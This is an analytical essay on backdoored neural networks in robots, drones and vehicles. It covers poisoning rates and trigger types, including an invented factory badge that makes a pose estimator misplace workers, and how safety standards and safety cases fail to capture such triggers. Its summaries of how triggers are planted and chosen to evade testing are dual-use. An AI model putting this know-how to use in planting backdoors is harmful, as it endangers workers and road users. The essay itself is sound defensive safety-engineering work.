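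Ahmari and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 73.3% on the triggered test set, but they do not say how many of its images contained the chessboard. If all of them did, the network still classified almost three quarters correctly, and the attack mostly failed. If only 30% did, as in the training set, accuracy on those images must have been about 19%, and the attack mostly succeeded. They also give no separate figure for each kind of error, although the difference matters for safety. Mistaking a safe pad for an unsafe one makes the drone fly on, which is dangerous mainly when the battery is low, while the opposite error makes it land on an unsafe pad.

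None of this carries over easily to a runway. A trigger for the runway network that Bruvik and colleagues analysed would have to move the marked corners consistently enough for the solver to still find a position that fits them. A large marking on the ground would also appear to change shape continuously as the aircraft descended.

### A trigger that nobody can photograph

A trigger can be a location rather than an object. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) attacked the network that turns a wheeled robot's position, heading and destination into wheel speeds. They imagined a robot that checks stock in a shop and regularly returns to a charging station. A small second network runs beside the controller and multiplies both wheel speeds by a number that is normally 1. The number changes when the robot is in a 20 by 20 centimetre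 square near the charging station, which makes the robot stop short of the charger in one version of the attack and speed up in the other.

The experiment ran entirely in simulation. The attacker adds the second network to a finished controller, for instance through a tampered software update, and never touches the training data, so there is no poisoning rate. The idea transfers to perception models, though this controller isn't one. In the invented cell, the trigger could be a worker standing on a particular floor tile while the arm reaches for a particular bin. Someone reviewing the video after an accident would see nothing unusual.

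### How often would a trigger appear by chance?

Testers may find a trigger that occurs in ordinary operation before delivery, but if they miss it, it can later hurt someone without an attacker being involved. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss a trigger that never occurs by chance, though that trigger is harmless until someone introduces it.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often by chance | Poisoning rate | Trials with the real thing | Result |
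|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common event | Robot arrives near its charger | Every recharge | None (added network) | None (simulation) | Robot stops or speeds up |
| Rare object | Oddly shaped or coloured cone | Cone-like shapes in 129 clean images | 10% | 100 images | 57% of lane points moved |
| Rare object | Patch of mud on the road | In no clean image | 10% | 50 images | 62% of lane points moved |
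| Made to order | Coated "Baby on Board" plate | Almost never, if only this plate works | 15% | About 500 recordings, apparently about 50 per figure | Car's box shrunk in 90% to 96% of cases |
| Made to order | Chessboard on a landing pad | Almost never | 30% | None | Accuracy 73.3%, against 96.4% on clean images |
| Conjunction | Circle on a red car | Less often than the circle alone | 20% | None | 92.04% of the car's pixels became road |

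Liao and colleagues got the counts for cones and mud by searching their clean data for shapes and textures that resembled the triggers. If they searched all 88,000 of CULane's training images, 129 is about one in 700. But a car may drive for weeks without passing a cone and then pass dozens at one set of roadworks, where the lanes are narrow and people are working beside them.

They used those 129 images to make the trigger rarer. Their method accepts a painted cone only if it differs enough from the ordinary cones in the data, since a backdoor that reacted to every cone would make mistakes on clean images and be easier to detect. They still report a false-positive rate of 8.2%, without explaining what it is a percentage of. It is unlikely to be a percentage of all clean images, because their detectors' accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on clean images from TuSimple, the highway dataset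 they mention in connection with this rate. It may mean that about one in twelve harmless objects that resemble the trigger sets off the backdoor.

An attacker chooses the trigger, but training determines how similar an object must be to set off the backdoor. Chaturvedi and colleagues made three plain-paper copies of their sign, with the same kind of design but without the special coating, and MVX-Net shrank the car in 46% to 51% of those cases. They present this as proof that the material matters, which it does. But "Baby on Board" signs are common, and if a paper one works about half the time, thousands of cars already carry a sign that can trigger the backdoor. Part of the 46% to 51% may be ordinary error, because the network had not trained on this sensor setup. Chaturvedi and colleagues recorded cars with no sign but do not report how often the network shrank them, so the effect of the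 paper signs can't be separated from that error.

The charging-station trigger has the opposite problem. Younesi and colleagues want their trigger to be a rare and plausible state that quality assurance would not think to test. They suggest combining a position with a heading and a destination, but the version they built depends on position alone, and the robot passes through that position whenever its battery runs low. A trigger's rarity also depends on where the machine works. A test in the actual shop would expose this one on the first recharge, but a test in the manufacturer's hall, with the charger at other coordinates, might run for months without exposing it.

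Adding a condition to a trigger never makes it more common, but how much rarer it becomes depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one worker in ten wears the badge and that workers crouch beside the arm in one visit out of fifty. If the two are unrelated, one visit in 500 sets off a backdoor that needs both. If the badge belongs to the maintenance crew, who crouch often in their work, the backdoor will be set off much more often.

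### Cases outside the laboratory

The researchers in these studies attacked only models they had built or trained for that purpose, and the experiments closest to real traffic took place on four closed roads. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025, also lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps. Most of those studies concern other kinds of attack, such as false laser signals.

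Evidence about products in service is even thinner. The scan of public models that Childress and colleagues cite did not confirm any working backdoor, and the files it covered may never have been used in a vehicle or a robot. Accident records are of little help because they don't separate planted errors from ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues, for example, cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that US regulators had on file by May 2024, but that is only a crash count. Younesi and colleagues similarly note that an operator could mistake their robot's sudden acceleration near the charger for a "freak accident" caused by a faulty sensor. To recognise a backdoor, an investigator would need to keep the model, suspect it, and try the right object in front of the camera, which few accident investigations have a reason to do. The absence of a confirmed case would therefore be weak evidence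 of how many backdoors exist.

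## How can a trigger be represented in a hazard analysis?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and for their causes. It can include backdoors even without a confirmed case, because engineers routinely analyse failures that nobody has seen yet. Deciding where to enter a backdoor is harder, because safety engineers have separate methods for breakdowns, poor performance and attacks, and a backdoor has something in common with each. Engineers also usually estimate how often a cause occurs, and nobody knows how often a trigger chosen by an attacker will appear.

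### The SOTIF chain

ISO 21448 explains how a system can cause harm when nothing in it is broken, and Abrecht and colleagues apply this explanation to neural networks. The network has a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in its specification or a weakness in its performance. When a triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the network gives a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle.

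Their example is a stop sign in a scene with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a network err. The insufficiency comes from brittleness, a network's tendency to change its answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the wrong output, and the car may drive on. A wrong output doesn't always keep the car from stopping. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops.

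The invented badge fits this chain. The functional insufficiency is the learned link between the badge and a false distance, and the triggering condition is a badge in front of the camera. The wrong output is a skeleton placed one metre too far away, and the hazardous behaviour is an arm moving at full speed next to a worker.

The definitions fit a backdoor less well, because a model that is right 98% of the time and wrong on one planted pattern does not perform badly in the usual sense. One could instead call the backdoor a gap in the specification. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody writes down the full behaviour of a neural network, and that the data and the training choices fix much of it implicitly. On this view, the 200 images with false labels were part of the specification, and the estimator learned what they contained. This reading is reasonable, but it means the analyst has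 to look for the problem in the data records, because the requirements document will look fine.

A triggering condition that someone controls also differs from a natural one such as fog. The rate at which fog occurs can be estimated from weather records, and its density does not depend on whether a worker is near the arm. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as typically a product of exposure and severity. An attacker who has the badge can show it when it will do the most damage, so exposure and severity are no longer independent.

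Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen sources of insufficiency in perception networks, but the list doesn't include poisoning or backdoors. The closest is poor label quality, which they say can introduce systematic errors into a model. A label check would catch the badge's false distances, but not the brightness gradient that Gulyás planted with correct labels.

### Fault, insufficiency or threat?

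The three main road-vehicle standards suggest three ways to classify a backdoor. They don't apply to a factory robot, but their categories are useful there too.

Under ISO 26262, a backdoor would be a systematic fault. The standard covers random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, and systematic ones, which come from how people designed or built the product. *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, a guide from the engineering company eInfochips, describes a systematic fault as one that appears deterministically. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove the cause, and that basic redundancy does not help because both copies fail alike. All of this is true of the badge. The same image gives the same error every time, and a second computer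 running the same estimator would make the same error.

Classifying a trigger as a systematic fault has two weaknesses. A fault normally means a departure from a specification, and a network's task is often hard or impossible to specify. The process measures that prevent systematic faults also mostly target honest mistakes, so a reviewer who catches a colleague's slip may miss poisoned images that someone prepared to pass review.

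Treating the backdoor as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 has the advantage of not requiring a malfunction. ISO's introduction to the standard lists failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as example causes, and it names machine learning as a field where such factors matter. The standard also requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk from unknown scenarios and to keep watching for new risks after the product is in use. Both requirements would help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered. But ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard's scope, which, read strictly, also excludes the adversarial patch in Abrecht and colleagues' example.

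ISO/SAE 21434 would classify the backdoor as a threat scenario, which describes an attacker, a means of attack, a vulnerability and an expected outcome. This is the only classification that includes intent, and it leads to controls on data suppliers and downloaded models. However, a security team may rate the attack and choose a control without learning that the arm has to stop at 0.8 metres. The attack may also have ended long before the harm, leaving security alarms nothing to detect when a worker puts on the badge.

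The classifications describe different stages of the same event. Someone attacks the training data, the finished model then has a systematic flaw, and a condition in the factory brings it out. The danger is that three teams each find a reason to leave the matter to another. The safest place for the main entry is the hazard analysis, where engineers record the harm, with a cross-reference to the threat analysis for the cause.

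### A workflow that joins safety and security

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, propose such a connection for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. They run hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, alongside threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434.

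1. Analysts define the item under study, which is the same for both procedures. Here it is a perception module that receives camera images and passes a list of objects or a labelled image to the planning software.
2. On the safety side, they ask how each weakness of the network could degrade the module's function. On the security side, they list the assets that need protection and the property to protect, such as integrity.
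3. They identify hazards and threat scenarios.
4. They assess each one. Hazards get ratings for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether a driver can still prevent the harm). Threats get ratings for impact and feasibility.
5. They classify the results. The hazard ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the development process has to be, and the threat ratings combine into a risk level.
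6. They write safety goals for the hazards and choose a treatment for each threat.

Pavlitska and colleagues apply this to five weaknesses of neural networks: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Poisoning appears under robustness, as an attacker who uploads manipulated images to a training dataset so that the network behaves incorrectly "in specific contexts". They never use the word backdoor, but this is a fair description of one. Its ratings stand out from those of the other threats:

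| Threat scenario in Pavlitska and colleagues | Feasibility | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images in the training data | High (easy injection) | High | Monitoring the integrity of the dataset |
| Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium (needs physical proximity) | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |
| Crafted object placed in the scene | Medium (physical access) | High | Robust training, detection |
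| Implausible object leads to wrong control decisions | Low (detectable if monitored) | Medium | Plausibility constraints |

Poisoning is the only threat rated as highly feasible in the workflow, but the rating seems to cover only half of the attack. A backdoor with a physical trigger also requires someone to put the trigger in front of the camera, and the workflow rates comparable steps as medium. If an attack is as hard as its hardest step, the badge attack would have medium feasibility, though its risk would probably stay high, as it does for the sticker. If the trigger is something that turns up anyway, such as a traffic cone, the attacker doesn't need to place it, and the high feasibility rating still applies.

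How easy the injection is also depends on where the data comes from. Anyone may be able to contribute to a public dataset, while fewer people could tamper with the images if a factory photographs its own workers. Pavlitska and colleagues say that the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or a panel of experts.

The workflow's security analysis begins with six assets but sets three aside because the network's weaknesses do not directly affect them. One of the three is the model update and training pipeline, which is where the manipulated images come in and where the recommended monitoring would have to take place. An analyst adapting the workflow for backdoors should put the pipeline back into the analysis, together with the downloaded models and outside training providers that belong to it.

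The other problem is that poisoning is listed as a threat but not as a hazard. The hazard for robustness is misclassification caused by crafted adversarial inputs, and its safety goal is robustness against manipulation "in sensor inputs or the environment". That goal could be read to include a trigger object. But an engineer who worked only from the hazard table would test for adversarial patches as if the model were unpoisoned, and would have no reason to ask who supplied the training images.

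### Guide words for machine learning

The chemical industry uses hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to find causes of hazards that nobody has thought of. A team divides a plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a tank, and combines each node's attributes with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". "Less flow", for example, is a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and possible remedies. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the procedure, under the name HILLS, to systems with machine-learning components.

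HILLS has three levels. The system level contains the hardware, users and data connections, as in an ordinary HAZOP. The lifecycle level contains the steps of building a model, such as data collection, labelling and deployment. The inner level contains the parts of the network. A deviation at the lower two levels cannot injure anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call its result a latent hazard. They gave some old guide words new meanings. For example, "less" now means too little data instead of too little water. They also added guide words, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an outside attacker has changed.

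They tested the method on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, one deviation was no data flow from the camera, which could make the robot wander into an unsafe area. One remedy was an acoustic guidance system as a second sensor. At the lifecycle level, they identified data poisoning at the data-collection node, caused by contaminated data. The remedy was to check the data's origin. At the deployment node, they identified a backdoor, caused by a disturbance inserted into the input. The remedy was a tool that explains the network's response to an input.

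HILLS names backdoors explicitly, which the joint workflow does not. However, its backdoor entry gives nearly the same cause as for an ordinary adversarial attack, a calculated disturbance of the input, and leaves out the training stage. Elsewhere, the paper states that such attacks can come through the dataset, the training or the model's structure. But a team that copied the table row would look for the problem in the camera image and miss that poisoning, which has its own entry, may be the cause of the backdoor.

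Failures are often confused with their causes. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list, pointed out that a published list of machine-learning failure modes mixed failures of the software component with failures in its development that could cause them. In the robot cell, the false labels are a cause, the backdoor is a property of the finished model, and the misplaced skeleton is the failure. An analysis that puts all three in one column cannot show where each remedy works.

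Qi and colleagues assume that remedies at higher levels are easier, so a team can stop before the inner level once it has dealt with every hazard. For a backdoor, whether the team can stop early depends on the remedy. The acoustic system would still help if the detector had been tampered with, because the acoustic system does not use the camera. Another of their remedies, keeping the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a chosen threshold, would not protect against the badge, because the backdoored estimator would meet the threshold.

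### Hazard contribution modes

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) start from a model's output and ask how it can contribute to a hazard. They sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether they are expected. An output is accurate if it is close enough to a reference value. It is expected if the model does about as well in operation as it did in validation, on inputs that the requirements cover.

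Outputs fall into four modes, depending on whether they are expected and whether they are accurate. An expected, accurate output can still be dangerous. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that correctly measures its distance from lane markings that road workers have removed. In the invented cell, the estimator places a worker who is 0.78 metres away at 0.82 metres. The error is within a 5-centimetre tolerance, but the arm does not stop. An expected output with error is, for example, a lane boundary that appears farther away than it is because of sensor noise. An unexpected but accurate output might make an aircraft bank left to avoid a collision, as it learned to do, when the rules of the air require both pilots to bank right. For an unexpected output with error, Smith and colleagues describe a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

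The badge seems to belong to the fourth mode, because nobody saw the one-metre error during validation. Smith and colleagues suggest two reasons for unexpected outputs, insufficient validation and dataset shift, which means that the data in operation differ from the training data. Validation was certainly insufficient for the badge, since the test data contained no images of it. Dataset shift describes the badge badly, because the training data contained 200 images of it. Making the training set more varied would therefore not address the cause of the error.

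The mode also depends on the reference used to measure error. Smith and colleagues use the ground truth where it is available, and in practice developers usually take that from the labels. Suppose the factory found the poisoned images and tested the estimator on them with their original labels. Every skeleton would be about a metre too far away, but the output would count as accurate because the labels contain the same error. The analysis can only assign the badge to the right mode if the reference distances come from an independent source, such as a tape measure or a second sensor.

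For the unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues rely less on prevention than on detection and recovery during operation. They suggest monitors that compare outputs with safety bounds, mechanisms that disengage the component, and redundant implementations that differ enough to disagree when one is wrong. These measures suit a planted error because they don't require the engineer to know its cause.

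### Unsafe control actions

Analysts can also avoid depending on a list of causes by starting with the commands the system gives. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI systems and describes four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the controllers and the processes they control, look for unsafe control actions, and then work out the scenarios that could lead to each.

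An unsafe control action has five parts. In the robot cell, the controller (the source) does not give (the type) the stop command (the control action) while a worker is within 0.8 metres (the context), and this leads to an arm moving next to a person (the hazard). The camera is not part of this description, so it applies whether the cause is a backdoor, a dirty lens or a broken cable. The analyst then looks for scenarios that could cause the unsafe action. A controller acts on its process model, which is its internal picture of the world, and in one scenario the estimator's feedback gives that model the wrong position for the worker.

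A controller in STPA can also be a person or an organisation, so the method can cover approval decisions that the other techniques can easily miss. The manager who approves the estimator for use is a controller, and the supplier's test report is the feedback. If the report gives an accuracy of 98% but omits who collected and labelled the training images, the manager can approve a backdoored model while doing the job correctly. The unsafe control action is "approves the estimator when the source of its training data is unknown", and an analyst can write a requirement to prevent it.

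Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA carried over to AI with few changes. Their three cases, in medicine and the creative arts, used a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and an image generator. None was a perception model in a machine that can hit someone. Qi and colleagues used HAZOP, which they consider easier to conduct and clearer to communicate. STPA is probably the better choice for working out who should have noticed the trigger, and HAZOP for working out which step of development to examine.

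### The robot cell, worked through

All numbers and ratings in this example are illustrative. The hazard row uses the columns of the joint workflow:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves while a person is within 0.8 metres | Serious injury | High: ten visits an hour | Poor: the arm is faster than the person | The arm stops before contact whenever a person is within 0.8 metres |

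None of these ratings depends on why the arm keeps moving. Exposure, for example, measures how often people come close to the arm, and the badge does not change that. A backdoor therefore adds a cause to an existing hazard, and the factory can decide how strict its development process has to be without knowing anything about attackers. The wording of the goal matters, though, because a goal such as "the estimator detects every person within 0.8 metres" would make the safety of the cell depend on the component that may contain the backdoor.

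The badge does make the hazard worse in one way. The estimator adds a metre to every distance, so a worker touching the arm would appear to be a metre away, and the arm would slow down but never stop.

A HAZOP team could find the effect with the traditional guide word "more", since "more distance than there really is" is a deviation in the data from the estimator to the controller. The cause needs an entry at the lifecycle level:

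| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Perturbed labels: workers with the badge appear a metre too far away | Estimator that reports a false distance when the badge is in view | Someone altered 200 of 20,000 images before training | Record of who supplied and labelled each image; second distance measurement that does not use the estimator |

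A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them are necessary.

```
Person missed: someone within 0.8 m appears farther away
└─ OR
   ├─ Ordinary miss (hidden joints, glare, unusual posture)
   └─ Triggered miss
      └─ AND
         ├─ The estimator contains the backdoor
         ├─ The badge is in view
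         └─ The estimator responds to the badge
```

The expected number of misses per hour is then

$$r = r_o + p_B \cdot v \cdot q \cdot s$$

where $r_o$ is the rate of ordinary misses, $p_B$ the probability that the estimator contains the backdoor, $v$ the number of visits per hour, $q$ the share of visits with the badge in view, and $s$ the attack success rate. With ten visits an hour, a badge on one visitor in ten and a success rate of 96%, the last three multiply to 0.96. A backdoored cell would miss someone about once an hour.

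Performance level d allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the ordinary branch uses up half of that. The triggered branch then has to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the factory would have to show that $p_B$, the chance of this backdoor being in its estimator, is at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in two million. Thumm and colleagues counted only the misses that end in contact, which would loosen this limit. If one miss in a thousand ended in contact, the limit would be about one in 1,900, but nobody has evidence to support that figure either.

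### Why the triggered branch has no defensible rate

One can estimate the probability of the ordinary branch by watching people walk around a robot for long enough. The same approach cannot estimate the probability of any event under the triggered branch's AND gate.

An estimator either has the backdoor or doesn't, and this doesn't change from hour to hour, so the backdoor's presence is not a rate. Suppose 1,000 cells run the same estimator and an expert puts the chance that it has a backdoor at one in a thousand. The average is 0.00096 triggered misses per cell per hour, but in practice either every cell would miss its badge wearers about once an hour or none ever would. The average could look tolerable for one cell even though injuries could occur in all 1,000 in the same week.

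There is also no population of estimators from which to estimate the probability of a backdoor. Supporting a figure such as one in a million would require examining a very large number of estimators with a method that reliably finds backdoors. Ordinary design faults have the same problem, which is why Microchip's definition describes systematic failures as "not mathematically predictable". Test results on clean data don't help, because the badge backdoor barely changes them.

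The probability that the badge appears is also hard to estimate. A factory can count its own badges, but an attacker can bring another, and can do so when a worker is already leaning over the arm. Multiplying the probabilities under the AND gate would then give the wrong result even if each one were right, because the multiplication assumes that the badge's appearance and the worker's position are independent. Unlike glare, an attacker who learns of the analysis can also change their behavior in response.

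### Three ways to fill the branch

An analyst who keeps the triggered branch has to annotate its events. One option is the conditional probability that the estimator errs when the backdoor and the badge are both present. That number comes from experiments and can be tested. In the invented cell it is 96%, but it depends heavily on the trigger and the conditions. The lane-detector attack of Liao and colleagues, for example, worked less well with real objects than with painted ones. For a trigger that nobody has found, there is no experiment, so the only cautious value is 1. A conditional probability is not misleading as long as its condition is stated with it. It would be a mistake to carry the 96% into the tree and multiply it by an undisclosed guess for $p_B$.

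Another option is an attack-feasibility rating. ISO/SAE 21434, as quoted on Vicky's personal page, defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions on an attack path. Security engineers can assign this rating without incident statistics and use it to decide where protection is worth the money. An estimator trained on a public dataset would get a higher feasibility rating than one trained on the factory's own images, and the rating would fall if the factory began to check the images.

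A rating of how easy an attack is cannot go into the formula, because it does not measure how often the attack will happen. An easy attack may never happen if nobody has a reason to carry it out, while a patient attacker may attempt a difficult one. Someone under pressure to complete the tree might decide that "low" means one in a million. The triggered branch would then contain a number that has no evidence behind it but looks just like the measured one in the ordinary branch.

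The remaining option is to assume that the trigger occurs. Qi and colleagues do something similar when they link threats, causes and remedies in a Bayesian network, a diagram used to calculate how the probability of one event affects another. They say the analyst may set the probability to 100% for threats that have no cause in the diagram. They offer this as a way to start the calculation, not as a safety policy, but it is a good policy for a component that nobody can verify is free of backdoors.

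In the robot cell, the assumption means setting $p_B$ to 1 and asking what else would stop the arm. Suppose the factory adds a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object without using the estimator. If the badge still appears in one visit out of ten, the scanner must miss no more than about one person in two million to keep the triggered branch below 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is the same figure as before, but it now applies to the scanner, whose manufacturer can test it and calculate a failure rate for its parts. If the analyst assumes the badge is in view at every visit, the requirement becomes ten times stricter, and stricter still if the estimator always responds.

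Under this assumption, the estimator gets no credit for safety. A manufacturer could fairly object that the scanner now provides all the protection, and that the cameras only let the arm run faster when nobody is near. The assumption also needs a limit. If the analyst supposes that an attacker controls the cameras, the scanner and the controller at once, no design will pass, and the analysis cannot help anyone choose between designs. Assuming that an attacker controls one component at a time is a sensible compromise, provided that the scanner and the estimator do not share a supplier, a training set or any software.

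For the cell, the analyst can combine the options by using each for a different purpose. The analyst can leave "the estimator contains the backdoor" in the tree as an undeveloped event, the symbol for a cause that nobody has broken down or quantified, and note the feasibility rating beside it. Engineers should design the scanner as if the backdoor is present. The 96% is useful for testing the scanner and the controller against a known trigger, since the engineers can print the badge, move a test dummy up to the arm and check whether the arm stops.

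## How would a safety case argue that a model has no harmful trigger?

The hazard analysis of the robot cell lists what could go wrong and gives engineers a reason to add a laser scanner. An assessor then uses the safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments, to decide whether the cell may go into service. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the arm stops before contact whenever a person is within 0.8 metres". Evidence supports the claim, and can include test results, data records or a calculation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

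A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on whether language models can help engineers find defeaters, describes them as gaps in evidence or reasoning that undermine a claim. In the cell, a video of the arm passing a worker at full speed would defeat the claim. False labels on the test images would defeat the evidence. The badge defeats the argument because the estimator's 98% score on the test images, though correct, doesn't measure how it performs on images with a badge.

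Engineers often draw large safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Such a diagram breaks each goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly, and shows assumptions and context beside the goals they apply to (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). Engineers also reuse good arguments as patterns, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous when a pattern doesn't suit the new case. Backdoors are such a case, because the main patterns for machine learning were written with accidental failures in mind.

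### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method, developed at the University of York, that covers the whole life of a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, each ending with an argument pattern for the developer to fill in. The developer works out the component's role in the safety of the system, turns this into requirements for the model, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it on unseen data and puts it into the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

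The AMLAS guidance does not mention poisoning or backdoors. The phrase "adversarial behaviours" appears once, in a list of reasons a deployed model might receive bad inputs. One note says that security requirements should count as safety requirements only if they "influence the safety criticality of the ML output". A requirement against the badge would easily meet this condition, so a developer could add one without changing the method, but the method would not prompt them to do so.

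The badge could get through at the data stage, where developers have to show that their data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. The 200 poisoned images come from the right cameras, show ordinary workers and don't upset the balance, so only the accuracy requirement could expose them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having several people agree on a label, or having experts check a sample. These checks might expose the badge's false distances but not a trigger planted with correct labels. But the pattern requires developers to justify which types of data requirement they considered, so they could add a fifth type covering where each image and label came from and who could have changed them.

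The deployment stage has a similar gap. The system has to stay safe when the model makes the errors its developers predicted, and they predict errors mainly from testing. The badge error never appears in the tests, so it isn't logged as a predicted error, and nobody designs a response to it.

### From crash rates to error rates

A car maker's main claim is about crashes, but tests of a perception model measure things like missed objects. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with an earlier template. Its sample claims include at most 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that finds 87% of traffic lights, but it has no argument showing how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The paper's own template, ISCaP, supplies such an argument.

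It starts with an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides this among dangerous combinations of a driving situation and a sequence of errors. For example, the car is waiting to turn left and fails to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames. The limit for each combination then depends on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often the two together end in a crash. Finally, the template splits the error rate by conditions that affect only perception. In simplified form,

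$$m = \sum_i P(c_i)\, m_i$$

where $m$ is the overall error rate, $P(c_i)$ is how often condition $c_i$ occurs, and $m_i$ is the error rate under that condition, which testers can measure. Every step above the test results is a mathematical deduction, so a reviewer can check it line by line.

Suppose the invented cell's analysts list bright light and dim light as conditions, and the estimator wrongly reports a person within reach as out of reach 1% of the time in both. They would calculate a total error rate of 1%. If one visitor in ten wears the badge, the true rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 96%, or 10.5%. The deduction is valid, but its result is about ten times too low because the analysts omitted the badge as a condition. They would have listed the error itself, since a person who appears too far away is an obvious danger. None of the template's claims concerns an attacker. Claims about the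 component's training would belong in the argument about the component itself, which Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues leave outside their scope.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines test results with evidence from operation. Its example is a model that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that the model misses a stop sign without giving a warning must be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, this allows fewer than 149 misses.

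They then add corrections. The car may leave the intended scope, for instance by crossing into France. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so they assume that the model always fails there. In the other direction, software in the car may catch some failures as they happen, and the car's GPS may reveal that it has left Germany. Together these give

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le p_{\text{test}}\,(1 - p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{det}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,(1 - p_{\text{detout}})$$

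where $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper limit on the failure rate from testing, $p_{\text{out}}$ the probability of being out of scope, $p_{\text{det}}$ the share of failures that the car catches, and $p_{\text{detout}}$ the share of out-of-scope use that it notices. With their values of 0.0005 for $p_{\text{out}}$, 0.30 for $p_{\text{det}}$ and 0.495 for $p_{\text{detout}}$, the limit on $p_{\text{test}}$ rises from 0.002 to about 0.0025.

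Wrong labels in the test data tighten the limit on misses again. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a real failure, so if one label in a thousand is wrong, they subtract 0.001 from the allowed failure rate. Without the other corrections, the number of misses then has to be below 64 instead of 149.

They do not mention deliberate manipulation, and a backdoor affects each term differently. If no test image contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't change $p_{\text{test}}$. The 0.30 for $p_{\text{det}}$ comes from a monitor that caught 85 of about 200 ordinary failures, which is no evidence that it would catch a planted one. If an analyst treated the badge as out of scope, the assumption that the model always fails there would be about right, but with a badge on one visitor in ten, $p_{\text{out}}$ would be 0.1, fifty times the whole target of 0.002. The label correction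 is the most robust to a backdoor, because it assumes the worst about every wrong label in the test set, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

Kläs and colleagues say their results are valid only if the test data are unseen, represent the conditions of use and have correct labels. A test set without badges could meet all three requirements on the day the factory collected it, but it stops being representative when someone brings a badge.

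They also argue, separately from the numbers, that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Evidence from the construction and analysis of the model belongs in this second argument because it doesn't produce a failure rate. Data records and searches for backdoors could also go there.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a model misclassifies a random input from operation. The estimate combines an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs, with checks that small changes to an input don't alter the answer. A trigger such as a printed badge changes some pixels far more than these checks allow for, and an attacker can change the profile after the assessment by handing out badges. The method also starts from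 a finished model, so the estimate doesn't account for where the training data came from.

### Why evidence against accidents can fail against an attacker

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) wrote of machine-learning components in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that "All faults can do is to increase the error rate". This is a reasonable view of accidental faults. It is also true of the badge in a narrow sense, since the cell's error rate rises when people wear it, but all the added errors fall on those people.

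An attacker can choose a trigger because it is missing from the test sample, which doesn't happen with accidental faults. A larger sample from the same sources doesn't help, and making the sample more representative of ordinary operation may even remove odd images that contained the trigger by chance.

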